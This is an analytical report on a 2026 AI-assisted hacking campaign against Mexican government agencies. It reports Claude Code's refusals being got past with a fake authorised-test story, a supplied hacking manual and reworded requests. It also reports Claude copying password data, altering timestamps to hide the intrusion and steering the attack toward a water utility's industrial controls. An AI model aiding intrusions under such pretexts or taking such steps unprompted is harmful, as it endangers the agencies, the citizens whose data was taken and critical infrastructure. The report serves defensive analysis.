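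It is much harder to tell whether one person did all the typing. A log of this kind records the text that reached the model, and perhaps the account and the time, but not who typed it. Because the agent kept written notes on each victim, anyone with access to the server could open a folder, have Claude read the notes and carry on. If two people had worked in shifts, the log would look the same as if one person had returned after a break. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke of banning "accounts", but that doesn't show that more than one person was involved, since one person can easily open several.

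The logs may also cover only part of the work, since Trend Micro saw the same attacker going after private companies. If that happened in the same weeks, either the operator was much busier than 22 prompts a day would suggest or someone else was handling those targets. Trend Micro at first suspected a link to the Brazilian campaign, because the two attackers chose many of the same tools and both wanted custom software for relaying traffic. It now tracks them separately, mainly because of the difference in language, but says the true relationship is unknown. The similarities could have arisen without any link, since two strangers who ask AI models for help with the same problem may well get similar suggestions.

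On this evidence, a single operator is more likely than not. One person could have handled the workload, and Gambit, the company that has published the most about the files, settled on that explanation. But Gambit was more confident in April than logs alone can justify, because two or three people sharing the work would have left much the same record.

The AI companies could probably narrow down how many people were involved. They can see when each account was active and from which network addresses, and they may hold payment details. Two people sharing an account would often show up as two devices, or as two places at once, unless they routed everything through the same relay. Rental records for the attacker's servers would also help. Messages between accomplices would settle the question, but finding them usually takes an arrest and a seized phone or laptop. More evidence may turn up, since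 Unit 42 links later intrusions in Mexico to the same activity.

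## What the AI did and what the operator did

The attacker's logs can't prove who was at the keyboard, but they are good evidence of how that person and the two models divided the work. By volume, Claude and GPT-4.1 did most of it. They ran most of the commands, wrote much of the code and read far more server data than a person could have. It is less clear who directed the attack, and Check Point and Trend Micro give quite different impressions.

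### How the operator combined the two models

Claude Code did the hands-on work inside the victims' networks. According to Check Point Research, it helped write exploits, map networks, gain higher access rights and link tunnels so the attacker could reach machines several steps further in. GPT-4.1 worked on the server data the attacker had already collected, and wrote its reports in Spanish.

The operator then used these reports to assign tasks to new Claude sessions. For example, if a report showed that a server held the password to a database, the next session could start with that database. Claude's work there would produce more data for GPT-4.1 to analyse, and the operator would use that analysis to set further tasks. Gambit also told Bloomberg that the attacker asked OpenAI's model how likely the victims were to detect the operation, as Claims Journal reports.

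A person seems to have carried the results from one model to the other. Live Science describes the attackers feeding the reports back to Claude themselves, and the program that gathered the data automated only the other half of the loop. GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports, but the operator typed only 1,088 prompts to Claude for all purposes, so more than half of the reports could not have had a prompt of their own. Either the operator skimmed the reports and picked out the promising ones, in which case a person was still selecting the targets inside the tax authority, or they had Claude read the files and do much of the selecting too.

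All 305 servers in the reports belonged to the tax authority, so the figures show the two-model method working on a large scale at only one of the nine victims. Dragos describes the same division of work between the models at the Monterrey water utility.

### What the counts measure

Gambit's main figures for the AI's part in the campaign are these:

| What Gambit counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Prompts typed by the operator | 1,088 |
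| Commands Claude ran in response | 5,317 |
| Sessions | 34 |
| Claude's share of remote command execution | About 75% |
| Reports written by GPT-4.1 | 2,597, on 305 servers |
| Custom attack scripts | More than 400 |

On average, each prompt led to about five commands, so a session of about 32 prompts contained about 156 commands. GPT-4.1 wrote an average of between eight and nine reports per server.

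An average of five commands per prompt suggests that the operator kept returning to give instructions, ask questions or change course, rather than leaving the AI to work alone. But very different ways of working could produce the same average. If Claude ran 150 commands after a single instruction and then answered 30 questions without running any, that session would have almost the same ratio as one in which the operator directed every step.

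The ratio also partly reflects the operator's preparations, which reduced the number of prompts needed. Claude Code normally asks the user before running a command, unless the user has already approved commands of that kind. This operator had a set of approved command patterns ready before the first attack, so Claude could run several commands in a row without anyone confirming each one.

A single command can also start a script that makes thousands of login attempts. According to Gambit's breakdown, quoted by Hackread, the attacker had 301 scripts in Bash, the language of the Linux command line, and 113 in Python, a general programming language. The scripts managed tunnels, tried passwords, extracted data, installed software and removed traces of the attack.

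A log that SOCRadar reproduces shows the pace better than the averages do. While working on an exploit, Claude edited its script eight times in seven minutes, trying again after each change. A person could have watched, but could hardly have diagnosed every failure and written every correction in that time. For this part of the work, at least, Claude was doing the technical thinking as well as writing the code.

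Commentators quote the 75% figure most often, but they describe it differently. Hackread reports that Claude Code ran about three-quarters of the remote commands sent to government computers. Live Science reports that the model generated and executed that share of the remote activity. Expert Insights attributes it to "AI-assisted workflows", which could also include commands that Claude drafted and the operator ran. If the figure counts commands, and Claude's 5,317 are the three-quarters, the attacker ran about 1,800 more without Claude.

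There is some reason to think those 1,800 commands mattered. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports Gambit's finding that AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work, but also that the attacker compromised several of the victim organisations with manual hacking methods. Claude may have taken over once the attacker was inside. Even so, several out of nine organisations is a large part of the campaign. Those break-ins could still account for few of the commands, because breaking in by hand might take a few dozen and searching the network afterwards many hundreds.

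The counts leave out other work too. Hackread quotes them as covering prompts and commands from sessions on the victims' live systems, so they may not include the time the operator spent building tools beforehand. They don't include opening the AI accounts, renting servers or deciding what to do with the stolen data.

Claude's share of the programming was probably larger than its share of the commands. It wrote the program that used GPT-4.1 and, according to Dragos, named it "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". The program's 49 modules were all based on publicly available techniques, for tasks such as searching for passwords, querying databases and moving between machines. Another program, which the attacker used to control compromised computers, went from a basic version to one fit for serious use within two days.

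Claude wrote the 17,000-line program, but the operator used it, reported back and asked for more. SecurityWeek describes Claude refining the program in response to the attacker's feedback, and Dragos describes Claude adding features and fixing failures as results came in from the intrusion. HEAL Security's *Hackers Used Claude AI to Attack on Water and Drainage Utility Systems* therefore overstates Claude's independence when it says that Claude wrote the program "on its own".

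### Who directed the attack

Check Point writes in a blog post that the attacker ran "the entire operation with commercial AI handling the exploitation work", and contrasts this with AI as "a productivity tool running in the background". Trend Micro, which read the attacker's conversations with Claude, found that the operator used the agent mainly as an assistant and did not fully hand over the operation. The operator supervised the agent, and interrupted and corrected it whenever it went in the wrong direction.

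Trend Micro's account deserves more weight on this point because interruptions and corrections would appear in the conversations. The manual break-ins also suggest that Check Point's phrase "the entire operation" is too broad.

The two companies' accounts are closer than these quotations suggest. Check Point Research's digest calls Claude an "interactive exploitation assistant", a description close to Trend Micro's. Trend Micro also lists the campaign among the first it has seen in which AI agents carried out attacks from the initial break-in to the theft of data. Both descriptions can be true if Claude carried out most of the steps while a person watched and decided what came next.

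Trend Micro lists 16 kinds of task that the operator gave the agent. They include setting up tunnels, installing backdoors, looking through configuration files and logs for passwords, checking for antivirus software, and searching databases and downloading copies of them. The list covers nearly everything an intruder does after getting in, but it doesn't include choosing a victim or deciding what to steal. Each is a limited task with a result the operator could check.

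The operator also relied on ordinary hacking software. Vulnerability scanners, which long predate language models, found the flaws in the victims' servers, and Claude then wrote scripts to exploit them. The operator connected Claude to a search engine for internet-connected machines and a database of software flaws. Some of what looks like Claude's own knowledge of the targets may therefore have come from tools the operator provided.

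One weakness in Trend Micro's evidence is that the compromises it dates using the conversations all fall within the first nine days. An operator new to this way of working might watch the agent closely at first and relax later. But Gambit's counts cover a longer period, and an average of 32 prompts per session doesn't suggest that the operator ever left the agent to work mostly alone.

The table combines what Gambit, Trend Micro and Dragos have said about who did what.

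| Part of the work | Operator | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Sought government identities and forged tax certificates | No known part |
| Choosing organisations | Started with the tax authority, then asked where else identity data might be | Claude gave advice when asked |
| Choosing machines inside a network | Set the tasks for each session | GPT-4.1 suggested targets and passwords; Claude proposed next steps |
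| Getting in | Used scanners; broke into several victims by hand | Claude wrote and corrected exploits |
| Working inside the network | Ran perhaps a quarter of the remote commands | Claude ran about three-quarters |
| Keeping notes | Ordered a folder of notes for each victim | Claude wrote the notes and read them in later sessions |
| Judging results | Interrupted and corrected Claude | Claude read the results of its commands and revised its scripts |

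The premise that AI did most of the work therefore holds up well for carrying out the attack and less well for directing it. The operator supplied the purpose and Claude supplied most of the means, but their contributions to the choice of targets are hard to separate. An operator who asks an AI model where else to find identity records, and then attacks whatever it names, has only formal control, while one who considers five suggestions and rejects four is using the model as a source of ideas. A count of how often this operator accepted, changed or rejected Claude's proposals would be better evidence of who was in charge than the 75% figure. The corrections would also be better evidence, and they bear on how much the operator understood.

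Claude sometimes took steps that nobody had asked for at the time. After the attacker gained full control of a civil registry server, Claude copied a protected file of password data and altered timestamps that might have revealed the intrusion. Check Point Research describes both steps as unprompted but consistent with the hacking manual that the operator had supplied at the start of the campaign. Because the operator's general instructions favoured such steps, Claude was closer to following those instructions than to acting on its own initiative.

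### The Monterrey water utility

A better example of AI initiative is Claude's discovery of the gateway at the Monterrey water utility. The attacker had probably got into the office network through a vulnerable web server or with stolen passwords, according to HEAL Security. The operator then gave Claude the broad task of gathering intelligence across the internal network. Dragos found that the operator had not previously aimed to attack operational technology.

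One server Claude found was running vNode, a product that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers. Staff can use it to monitor and control the equipment through a web page on the internal network. According to Dragos, Claude recognised what the server was within hours of the attacker gaining access to the office network. Claude prioritised it because of its connection to critical national infrastructure.

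Claude then examined the login page, found that it relied on a single password, and rated guessing that password as the most promising way in. It researched the manufacturer's documentation and compiled lists of the product's default passwords, guesses based on the utility's name and, according to HEAL Security, passwords stolen earlier from other government systems. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker was ever able even to see how the water system was running.

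This goes well beyond what happened on the civil registry server. The operator had told Claude nothing that pointed it towards industrial systems, and seems to have known little about them. Claude's recommendation also briefly changed the direction of the attack. The operator had set out to steal identity records, but tried to open a gateway to a city's water controls because Claude suggested it.

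Recognising the gateway may have been easier than it sounds. The web page of a commercial product usually carries the product's name, and the manufacturer had published documentation explaining what the product was for. Connecting the two requires wide reading more than insight. But Claude picked out a page that someone who had never worked with industrial systems could easily have missed in a long list of servers. Dragos's main warning is therefore that a model that points out industrial systems could lead attackers to them who otherwise know only how to break into office networks. Such attackers far outnumber those who know anything about industrial networks.

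Claude's initiative had limits. It was working on a task the operator had set, and the operator could have rejected its recommendation. Trying default and reused passwords is also one of the most common methods of attack. Jay Deen, the Dragos analyst who wrote about the case, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had begun "developing plausible access paths", but none of them worked. Dragos has said that it does not currently see AI independently carrying out attacks on industrial systems.

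The trade article *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (Expert Insights, 2026) conflicts with Dragos's account on nearly every important point. It dates the breach to late 2024, while Dragos dates it to January 2026. It names the attacker as "Bauxite Limeade", which it says is a group Dragos tracks, but Dragos found no overlap with any group it knew and, according to SecurityWeek, tracks the activity under a temporary label, TAT26-12.

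The article's more important error here is its description of Claude's role. Most of the artifacts that Dragos examined were malicious scripts that AI had written, but the article says that Claude provided no exploit code or attack tools and served only as a reference work on industrial systems. If the article were right, the operator would have done nearly all of the technical work in Monterrey. Its source for all of this is Dragos, so there is no reason to prefer its version to the one Dragos published.

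### Refusals and the AI companies' statements

Claude refused some requests, and the operator had to get past those refusals. In the first session, Claude called the instructions about deleting logs "red flags" and replied that in a legitimate bug bounty "you don't need to hide your actions". The operator got past this objection with a hacking manual. According to Check Point Research, the manual continued to influence later sessions, so the operator did not have to overcome the same objection every time.

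Trend Micro found that Claude was still cautious, and frequently refused, when a prompt explicitly identified the target as a government body. The operator got past this only after repeated attempts to present the work as an authorised security test. Eyal Sela of Gambit, quoted by Live Science, said of the campaign as a whole that Claude questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to create certain tools. Hackread reports that the operator responded to refusals by rewording the request.

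Some of the 1,088 prompts were presumably attempts to persuade Claude after it had refused, and led to no commands. The prompts that Claude accepted must therefore have led to rather more than five commands each. The refusals also show that much of Claude's help depended on the false story the operator told it, a contribution that doesn't appear in any count of commands.

Anthropic's account agrees with Gambit's, including that Claude still refused some requests after the campaign was under way. The company told Bloomberg that it uses examples of malicious activity to improve Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, one of its newest models at the time, included probes that can disrupt misuse. It is uncertain whether such measures would have stopped this operator, who was pretending to be an authorised tester, because authorised testers ask for much of the same technical help as criminals do.

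OpenAI's response is harder to match with the evidence. It said its tools had refused to comply, but in the same Bloomberg story Curtis Simpson of Gambit said the thousands of reports included "ready-to-execute plans".

Both could be true, because OpenAI's statement covers only the attempts it had identified. A question about how to move through somebody else's network looks a lot like hacking, but a request to describe a server's settings and running programs could come from the people who maintain it. Check Point Research notes that advanced attackers often split their work into smaller requests that look less risky. Sending server data to the model for routine-looking analysis could have made the work look less risky too, whether or not the operator intended it. OpenAI's tools might have refused the obvious requests but answered the program's.

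Timing could also explain part of the conflict. OpenAI made its statement in February, more than six weeks before Gambit published the full report, and may not yet have traced everything the attacker had done with its models. But neither explanation makes the safeguards look very effective. If Simpson's description of the reports is accurate, GPT-4.1 was giving the operator the next machines to attack and the passwords to use, which is hard to mistake for routine maintenance.

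## How much skill the operator needed

The operator's skill was probably somewhere between a beginner's and an expert's. On the published evidence, they could break into poorly defended networks and were good at organising work for AI agents, but they knew little about some of the systems they got into and were careless with their own server. People who have read much the same material disagree about the operator's skill partly because they are looking at different abilities.

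"Skill" here covers at least four abilities. The first is writing attack code, such as exploits. The second is knowing a particular kind of system, such as industrial controls or a tax authority's login service. The third is directing an operation, which means choosing goals, noticing when something has gone wrong and finding another way forward. The fourth is operational security, which means taking care not to leave evidence or expose the attacker's own systems. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another, and AI helps more with some than with others. A model can write a script in seconds, for example, but a person still has to choose the operation's goals, including what to steal.

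In the remarks the press has quoted, Gambit's researchers say more about how the operator worked than about the operator's skill. The best guide to that skill is therefore what the operator did and the opinions of other companies that examined parts of the attack.

### Writing attack code

Claude wrote most of the code that investigators recovered. Dragos found that the code relied on publicly documented techniques, and that the campaign stood out for how quickly AI put them to use. Trend Micro concluded that AI had probably also helped write a backdoor the operator installed on victims' servers. The backdoor had long explanatory comments, emoji in its messages and unusually thorough error handling, all common in AI-written code. The operator also had the agent do the routine job of packaging the backdoor as a standalone program.

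There is little sign that the operator could program well, but that is only weak evidence that they couldn't. Their reliance on public techniques is even weaker evidence, because some of the victims ran software that its makers no longer supported, and a very good hacker would also have started with the known flaws in it. Inventing a new method takes time and is mainly worthwhile when the old ones fail.

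After Claude first refused to help, the operator took only two minutes to supply a hacking manual of about a thousand lines. Hayadan infers from the timing that another AI probably wrote it. That is possible, but the operator could also have pasted in a manual that already existed. SOCRadar reports that the operator had prewritten prompts before the first attack, and guides of this kind are easy to find online.

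### Knowing the systems

The operator's clearest gaps were in their knowledge of particular systems. Dragos noted their ignorance of operational technology. According to Hayadan, the operator also admitted to not understanding CIEC, the tax authority's login system, and Claude responded with a detailed document on how it was built. The document included diagrams and tables, and traced how passwords, biometric data and phone numbers moved through the system. SOCRadar also reports that the operator asked about unfamiliar systems and received technical guidance that helped the operation continue.

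Intruders normally spend much of their time working out how an organisation has connected its systems, so not knowing this doesn't make the operator an amateur. A question about how Windows networks handle passwords in general would be stronger evidence of inexperience, because people who regularly attack such networks know the answer. Neither Hayadan nor SOCRadar gives an example of such a question.

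Claude's help still mattered. The lookup application behind the forged tax certificates, for instance, would have been hard to build without knowing how the authority's data sources fitted together. To learn this without Claude, the operator would have needed a long time with the authority's code and files, or help from someone who worked there. Claude substituted for skill in a limited way, by supplying knowledge of one victim's systems that even an experienced hacker would have had to acquire.

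The operator seems to have supplied some of the specialist knowledge. They chose to forge certificates of tax status, which Mexican employers and banks often ask for, so they probably knew a good deal about Mexican paperwork, though not necessarily about servers.

### Directing the operation

The best evidence of the operator's skill is how they organised the attack. They prepared the project weeks in advance, set up servers to run it from, had the agent keep separate notes on each victim and used a second model to read server data in bulk. Combining models and building custom pipelines puts them nearer the advanced end of the rough scale in Check Point Research's May digest, though the digest includes no test of anyone's ability.

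Much of the skill the operator showed was in using AI agents rather than in hacking. Programmers who use Claude Code also keep notes in project folders and approve routine commands in advance, so a software developer with no criminal experience could have had the same habits.

The choice of outside services reveals more about the operator's skill. Someone who thinks to connect an agent to Shodan, the search engine for internet-connected machines, and VulDB, the database of software flaws, knows what an intruder needs to find out about a target. Using tunnels to bring the agent inside the victims' networks was also a workable plan, though Claude may have suggested some of these choices.

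Judging by the corrections, the operator had a direction in mind and followed the agent's work closely enough to see when it strayed. But telling an agent to leave one server alone and go back to another takes attention more than expertise. Finding a mistake in the agent's code, or a way into a machine that it had overlooked, would be much stronger evidence of technical skill, and Trend Micro gives no example of either.

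Some intrusions failed because the agent could not find a way through a well-configured network, and the operator didn't find one either. There may have been no way through, but an expert should sometimes succeed where the agent gives up, so these failures are a reason not to rate the operator's skill too highly.

The operator did recover sensibly from some failures. When the attempts on the water utility's gateway failed, they went back to stealing data elsewhere. Because so many targets were poorly defended, knowing when to move on may have been more useful than being able to break into a difficult network.

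### Operational security

The operator made some effort to avoid detection on the victims' machines. They brought up deleting logs in their first session with Claude, and later asked OpenAI's model how likely the victims were to notice the intrusion. Nobody has publicly named them, so they also seem to have kept their identity secret. But they left their conversations with Claude where strangers could read them.

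The operator may not have been responsible for all the care taken, or for leaving the server exposed. Claude altered some telltale timestamps unprompted, although the operator's manual encouraged such steps. Trend Micro blames the exposed server on "improper" settings and does not say who chose them. An AI agent could have left the server open when asked to set up a place to receive stolen files, in which case the operator's mistake was failing to check it.

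The operator took another risk by using commercial AI. Check Point Research found members of criminal forums recommending models that attackers run on their own machines, because AI companies can't monitor those. This operator instead used accounts at two American companies, which later banned the accounts. The operator may have been careless, or may have accepted the risk because commercial models were generally more capable than the ones an attacker could run privately.

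### A struggling attacker in April 2026

Another attacker in Mexico seemed less competent. In September 2026, Unit 42 published a study of two campaigns in Latin America, one of which hit a transport organisation, along with federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. That April, Unit 42 saw the attacker, already inside the network, repeatedly fail to copy the files where Windows stores password data. The attacker tried a numbered series of scripts, fixing errors along the way and adding a check that the output had been saved. They eventually found a workaround, then had trouble connecting to their own server.

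Unit 42 considers this trial and error consistent with the use of a language model. It also found NextChat, an open-source web interface for chatting with different AI models, running on a server connected with the campaign. Unit 42 judged from the early failures and the chat interface that the attacker had relied on AI to write the workaround scripts. Later in the study, it states this as fact: "The AI provided the necessary tactical workaround".

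The inference is plausible, but the study doesn't quote a prompt in which the attacker asked for such a script. People also number their scripts and fix them one error at a time, and a chat interface on a server doesn't show what anyone typed into it. Gambit's evidence about the attacker it studied is much stronger because Gambit has the prompts and the commands that followed.

Unit 42 identifies its Mexican campaign only with Operation Escaneo, which the security company CloudSEK documented. It cites Gambit's report as earlier work on attackers who used several language models, but does not say that Gambit's attacker was the one in its own study. The study is easy to misread on this point because Unit 42 discusses Gambit's and CloudSEK's reports together and says that both describe attackers using models such as Claude and GPT-4.1 to solve problems.

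CloudSEK doesn't claim that the attackers were the same either. It attributes Operation Escaneo, with medium confidence, to a hacking group called Mexican Mafia, and notes that there was no such attribution for the breach Gambit described. It then says with high confidence that the Escaneo attacker is "following the same footsteps", which could mean imitation or just similar targets and methods. The fumbling in April is therefore not evidence of how skilled the operator behind the earlier breach was.

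### Whether careless attackers are unskilled

The April campaign is a better test of whether poor operational security implies poor technical skill. Unit 42 saw the open chat interface as a basic failure by the operators, and then wrote about "less skilled and experienced actors" adopting AI. CloudSEK concluded almost the opposite about the same activity, describing a "well-resourced, operationally disciplined group".

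CloudSEK based its view on files from another server, which Unit 42 says received data stolen in the campaign. The attackers had their own scanning program, which looked for weaknesses across many machines at once and passed them on for exploitation. They had modified public exploits to avoid crashing the target, and they kept notes on how to reach each victim. They also cracked stolen passwords on their own machines to avoid sending them across the internet. Yet CloudSEK could see this only because the attackers had left the files in a directory open to the public.

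Both companies could be right about what they saw, since an attacker can take care over the tools used against victims and still neglect the folder where the results are stored. But AI can now write much of an attacker's toolset, so impressive tools are weaker evidence of skill than they used to be. CloudSEK may therefore have overrated the attackers, and Unit 42 may have underrated them because of one exposed page.

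Other cases suggest the same. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) uses data from a server that the operator of that mass-hacking platform left exposed to show that the operator chose victims with some care and checked the stolen data. Gambit's *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) uses another operator's server to reconstruct a campaign that compromised at least 27 companies in six days. But *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a supposed beginner who broke into 14 companies. That hacker also left serious gaps in the work, so effective attackers and apparent novices make similar mistakes.

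These examples can't show how common such mistakes are among skilled attackers, because careless attackers are heavily overrepresented in the known cases. Leaving the conversations exposed does make it less likely that the operator in the Mexican breach was a seasoned professional, since protecting one's own server is a basic precaution. But it is much weaker evidence about whether they could break into other people's servers.

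AI can also make an ordinary mistake, such as leaving a server open, look worse. A hacker who typed every command might expose tools, stolen files and perhaps a list of commands. An operator who works through an AI agent can also expose their conversations with it, including every vague request, false start and question about something they didn't understand, which a hacker working without AI would have kept to themselves.

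### Whether using AI means needing it

Using AI for a task doesn't show that a person couldn't do it. The attackers in Anthropic's September report on misuse of its models (Anthropic, 2026) include suspected state-sponsored groups and commercial spyware vendors. Many of these presumably have people who can write exploits, and they may use Claude to save time, as competent programmers do.

The Brazilian campaign in Unit 42's study is a less clear example. Its attackers used custom malware but also showed signs of relying on AI for their scripts. They tried to install nine versions of one tunnelling tool within two hours, so even attackers with their own tools can work by trial and error. Trend Micro, which also studied that tool, thinks AI probably helped write it, so custom malware doesn't prove that its users knew how to program.

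A victim also cannot easily judge an attacker's skill from the commands that reach its servers. Check Point Research notes that commands run by AI closely resemble the work of a skilled person. A beginner with a good model could therefore leave much the same traces as an expert.

The questions someone asks an AI are better evidence of what they don't know than the tasks they give it. People often delegate work they could do themselves, but they have less reason to ask for an explanation of something they already understand. The operator's question about the tax authority's login system is therefore a fairly clear sign of a gap in their knowledge, but they may have been able to write the exploits that Claude wrote for them.

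What the operator did without AI is better evidence of their skill. Gambit found that they broke into several of the nine organisations by hand, and Expert Insights reports a mix of manual techniques and AI-assisted automation. CovertSwarm, a company that tests clients' defences by attacking them, has suggested that the attackers already had access to the servers when they turned to Claude. Hayadan disputes this because, in the conversation in Gambit's full report, the operator asks Claude to break into a server and Claude does so.

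Hayadan is probably right about the tax authority. SOCRadar also describes Claude helping to write and refine the exploit that first let the operator run commands there. But the operator did not have to get into all nine organisations the same way, and CovertSwarm's description may fit some of the others better.

These accounts leave out details needed to judge how much skill the manual break-ins took. A patient amateur can run a ready-made exploit against an old server, but finding a way into a well-maintained one takes far more experience. Even if all the manual break-ins were easy, the operator was able to get into some government networks without Claude.

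## Whether it would have taken a team without AI

The operator broke into several of the nine agencies by hand, so part of this campaign could have happened without AI. How much is a matter of judgement, because nobody attacked the same agencies in the same weeks without AI. The claim that one person would have needed much longer without AI is far better supported than the stronger claim that one person could not have done it.

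### The jobs in an intrusion team

SOCRadar writes that an attack on this many networks would normally need several people "handling exploitation, reconnaissance, privilege escalation, scripting, and infrastructure analysis". But one person can do these tasks one after another.

The table compares what AI did in this campaign with what a lone hacker could have used instead. Nobody measured the savings, so the last column is a rough judgement.

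| Job | What AI did | The alternative for a lone hacker | Likely saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding ways in | Wrote scanning scripts and read the results | Ordinary vulnerability scanners | Small |
| Writing exploits | Wrote and corrected code for known flaws | Published exploit code, adapted by hand | Hours or days for each awkward flaw |
| Moving through networks | Set up tunnels and tried stolen passwords | Free tools for the same tasks | Moderate |
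| Building tools | Wrote control software and a large data-gathering program | Existing hacking tools | Days or weeks, if the tools had to be custom-made |
| Reading data | Described hundreds of servers | Keyword searches and reading by hand | Large |
| Translating | Wrote reports in Spanish | The operator's own Spanish | Very small |

AI saved little in finding ways in. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), an analysis of files and Claude conversations from one of the attacker's servers, describes Claude writing scripts to scan government portals and then picking out weaknesses from the results. Ordinary scanners do much of this already, and the operator had one. (Oasis Security also describes a single attacker, but doesn't explain how it ruled out a second.)

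Claude saved more time on exploits. Hackers often publish code for known flaws, but it may fail on a particular server because the software version or settings differ. Claude could correct such failures within minutes, while a person might need an afternoon or several days for each one. Across 20 exploits, the difference could add up to weeks. Still, an intruder needs only one working exploit to get into a network, and can usually give up on a difficult server and try the next.

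Dragos estimated that AI saved days or weeks on building tools. That estimate assumes the attacker needed custom tools. The large program used only public techniques, and free tools already do much of what it did. A hacker without AI would probably have downloaded those tools and put up with their limitations instead of spending weeks writing 17,000 lines of code.

AI-written code may have helped the operator stay hidden. Trend Micro points out that security software can recognise well-known hacking tools, whereas scripts that an AI agent writes for each task are different every time and harder to spot. But the operator also used several well-known tools on the victims' networks, and no victim is known to have shut the operator out because of them.

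The best argument that AI saved a lot of work concerns reading data. Trend Micro writes that AI can almost immediately check source code, settings and logs for passwords and mistakes, a task that used to require slow manual review. If an analyst needed an hour for each of the tax authority's 305 servers, reading about them all would take nearly eight 40-hour weeks. That is longer than the whole campaign, and it covers only one victim.

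A human intruder, however, would have searched the files for words such as "password", looked closely at the most promising machines and ignored the rest. It is also unclear how much of the AI's analysis the operator used. CovertSwarm's *Claude Jailbroken To Attack Mexican Government Agencies* notes that Gambit's first account didn't clearly separate the plans AI wrote from the plans the attacker carried out. If the operator acted on only a few dozen of the reports, a human team could have done without the others. But an intruder who reads selectively misses things, as most people who knew nothing about industrial systems would have missed the gateway at the Monterrey water utility.

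Language was hardly an obstacle, because the operator wrote to Claude in Spanish and the victims were Mexican. At most, GPT-4.1's Spanish reports saved the operator some reading in English. Translation would matter much more to someone attacking a country whose language they didn't speak.

AI also gave the attacker some of a team's ability to work on several things at once. Dragos found that the attacker copied data from several systems at the same time, though a simple script can do that. Pursuing leads in several networks is harder for one person, because each network is laid out differently and the person has to remember where they left off in each. Claude's notes on each victim helped with this. A disciplined hacker can keep notes too, but few would write down as much during a break-in.

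### Where the estimates of time saved come from

Every published comparison with human hackers is an estimate, since there is no human attack on these agencies to time. Some are little more than advertising. Portnox writes that GPT-4.1's analysis of the tax authority's servers took hours and "would have taken a team of analysts weeks". A graphic in Xcitium's *Claude AI and Critical Infrastructure* gives 14 days for "human pace" and four hours for "AI speed". Both companies sell security products, which seem more urgent if attackers have become much faster.

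The figures in Xcitium's graphic cannot be measurements of this breach, though they look like measurements. They imply that AI made the work 84 times faster, so the seven-week campaign would have taken a human more than 11 years. Gambit's best-known figure, 75%, is Claude's share of the remote commands in the attack, but the graphic wrongly presents it as the share of Claude's output that was remote commands.

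Dragos's estimate is more credible because its analysts examined the scripts and study intrusions for a living. They could see that the attacker's control software was ready for serious use within two days. But the "days or weeks" it would have taken without AI is their expert judgment of how long such work usually takes, and a good programmer borrowing from existing code might need less. Dragos also writes that mapping a network and picking out the important systems takes "considerably longer" by hand, but doesn't say how much longer.

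Saving a lot of time on one step can also make little difference to the total. The operator still had to choose victims, argue with Claude, read its answers and sleep. If AI cuts a day of programming to an hour but the operator then takes two days to decide what to do next, the job takes a little over two days instead of three.

### How weak the targets were

Another explanation for the breach is that these agencies were easy to break into. Gambit itself says that ordinary measures, such as installing updates, changing passwords and dividing networks into separate zones, would have addressed the flaws the attacker used. Oasis Security found outdated web applications, weak or default login settings, and portals that let anyone guess passwords without limit. Such guessing takes more persistence than skill, and CovertSwarm likewise says that attacking internal services that never lock anyone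 out takes patience, not sophistication.

Portnox blames the attacker's reach inside the tax authority on a flat network, meaning one with few internal barriers. That fits with an attacker who could collect data from 305 servers. Weaknesses like these also reduce the number of people an attack needs, because an attacker doesn't need a specialist in moving between machines if one stolen password opens most of them.

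Some of the risks had been public for years. At the Mexico City health department, the attacker exploited a server running the email software Zimbra. Hacktivists stole the Mexican defence ministry's emails in 2022, and the digital-rights group EFF reports that the ministry also used Zimbra and that audits had warned of its weaknesses. In October 2024, press reports warned that more than 80 Mexican agencies might be exposed through this kind of software. One agency they named, the secretariat of the national anticorruption system (SESNA), replied in *Sobre la supuesta vulnerabilidad a la seguridad de la información* (2024) that it didn't use Zimbra. So the press list wasn't entirely reliable, and the flaws may have differed from case to case. But the health department had at least 14 months' public warning that attackers might get in through its email software.

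Mexico's earlier attempts at a national cybersecurity policy failed to win political support, according to Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company.

The failed attacks also fit this explanation. Trend Micro concludes from those against well-configured networks that AI agents "cannot conjure vulnerabilities and misconfigurations". Patching and careful handling of passwords held the attacker back at the Monterrey water utility, and SOCRadar also credits a Windows setting that makes computers verify the messages they exchange.

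These failures count against the idea that AI replaced a team of specialists. Specialists are most valuable when the obvious methods don't work, because they might discover a new flaw, trick an employee or buy access from an insider. If AI had given the operator those abilities, he or she should have breached some of the well-defended targets too. This isn't conclusive, because human teams also fail and Trend Micro doesn't say how many attacks failed. But the operator did well against weak targets and badly against strong ones, as one would expect of a competent person working unusually fast.

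The operator of the earlier breach may have been among the attackers Unit 42 saw struggling in Mexico in April 2026. Unit 42's records of the April campaign include the address of the server Oasis Security examined and date its use to 27 February. This overlap is stronger evidence of a link than similar targets and methods, but it is not proof, because hosting companies reassign addresses.

AI may have mattered even though the targets were weak. The flaws were old and many people could have used them, so they alone don't explain why somebody got into nine government bodies within a month. The best argument for AI's importance is that it made using old flaws at many agencies at once less work. Agencies may share the same outdated software, but each has its own accounts, databases and connections between them, which an intruder has to work out again at every victim. Dragos found that AI let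 the attacker adapt quickly to a network without knowing beforehand how it was set up. The pace of six government bodies in nine days is consistent with this.

This explains the speed well, but it also implies that one person could have done much the same thing more slowly, unless somebody had stopped them first. Most of these agencies seem unlikely to have done so, since they had left known flaws unfixed and none is known to have expelled the attacker during the seven weeks. But someone who needed a year to rob nine agencies might well have stopped after two or three.

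### Comparable breaches without AI

People broke into governments and companies on a large scale before they had AI agents. In 2015 somebody stole the emails and source code of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. In 2022, before ChatGPT launched that November, a hacktivist collective called Guacamaya stole the Mexican defence ministry's emails. The people behind the Chronus leak of Mexican government data in January 2026 could have used AI, but nobody has reported that they did.

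| Breach | Attackers | Time | Data | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team, 2015 | One, by the hacker's own account | About 100 hours' work, by the same account | More than 400 gigabytes | A previously unknown flaw |
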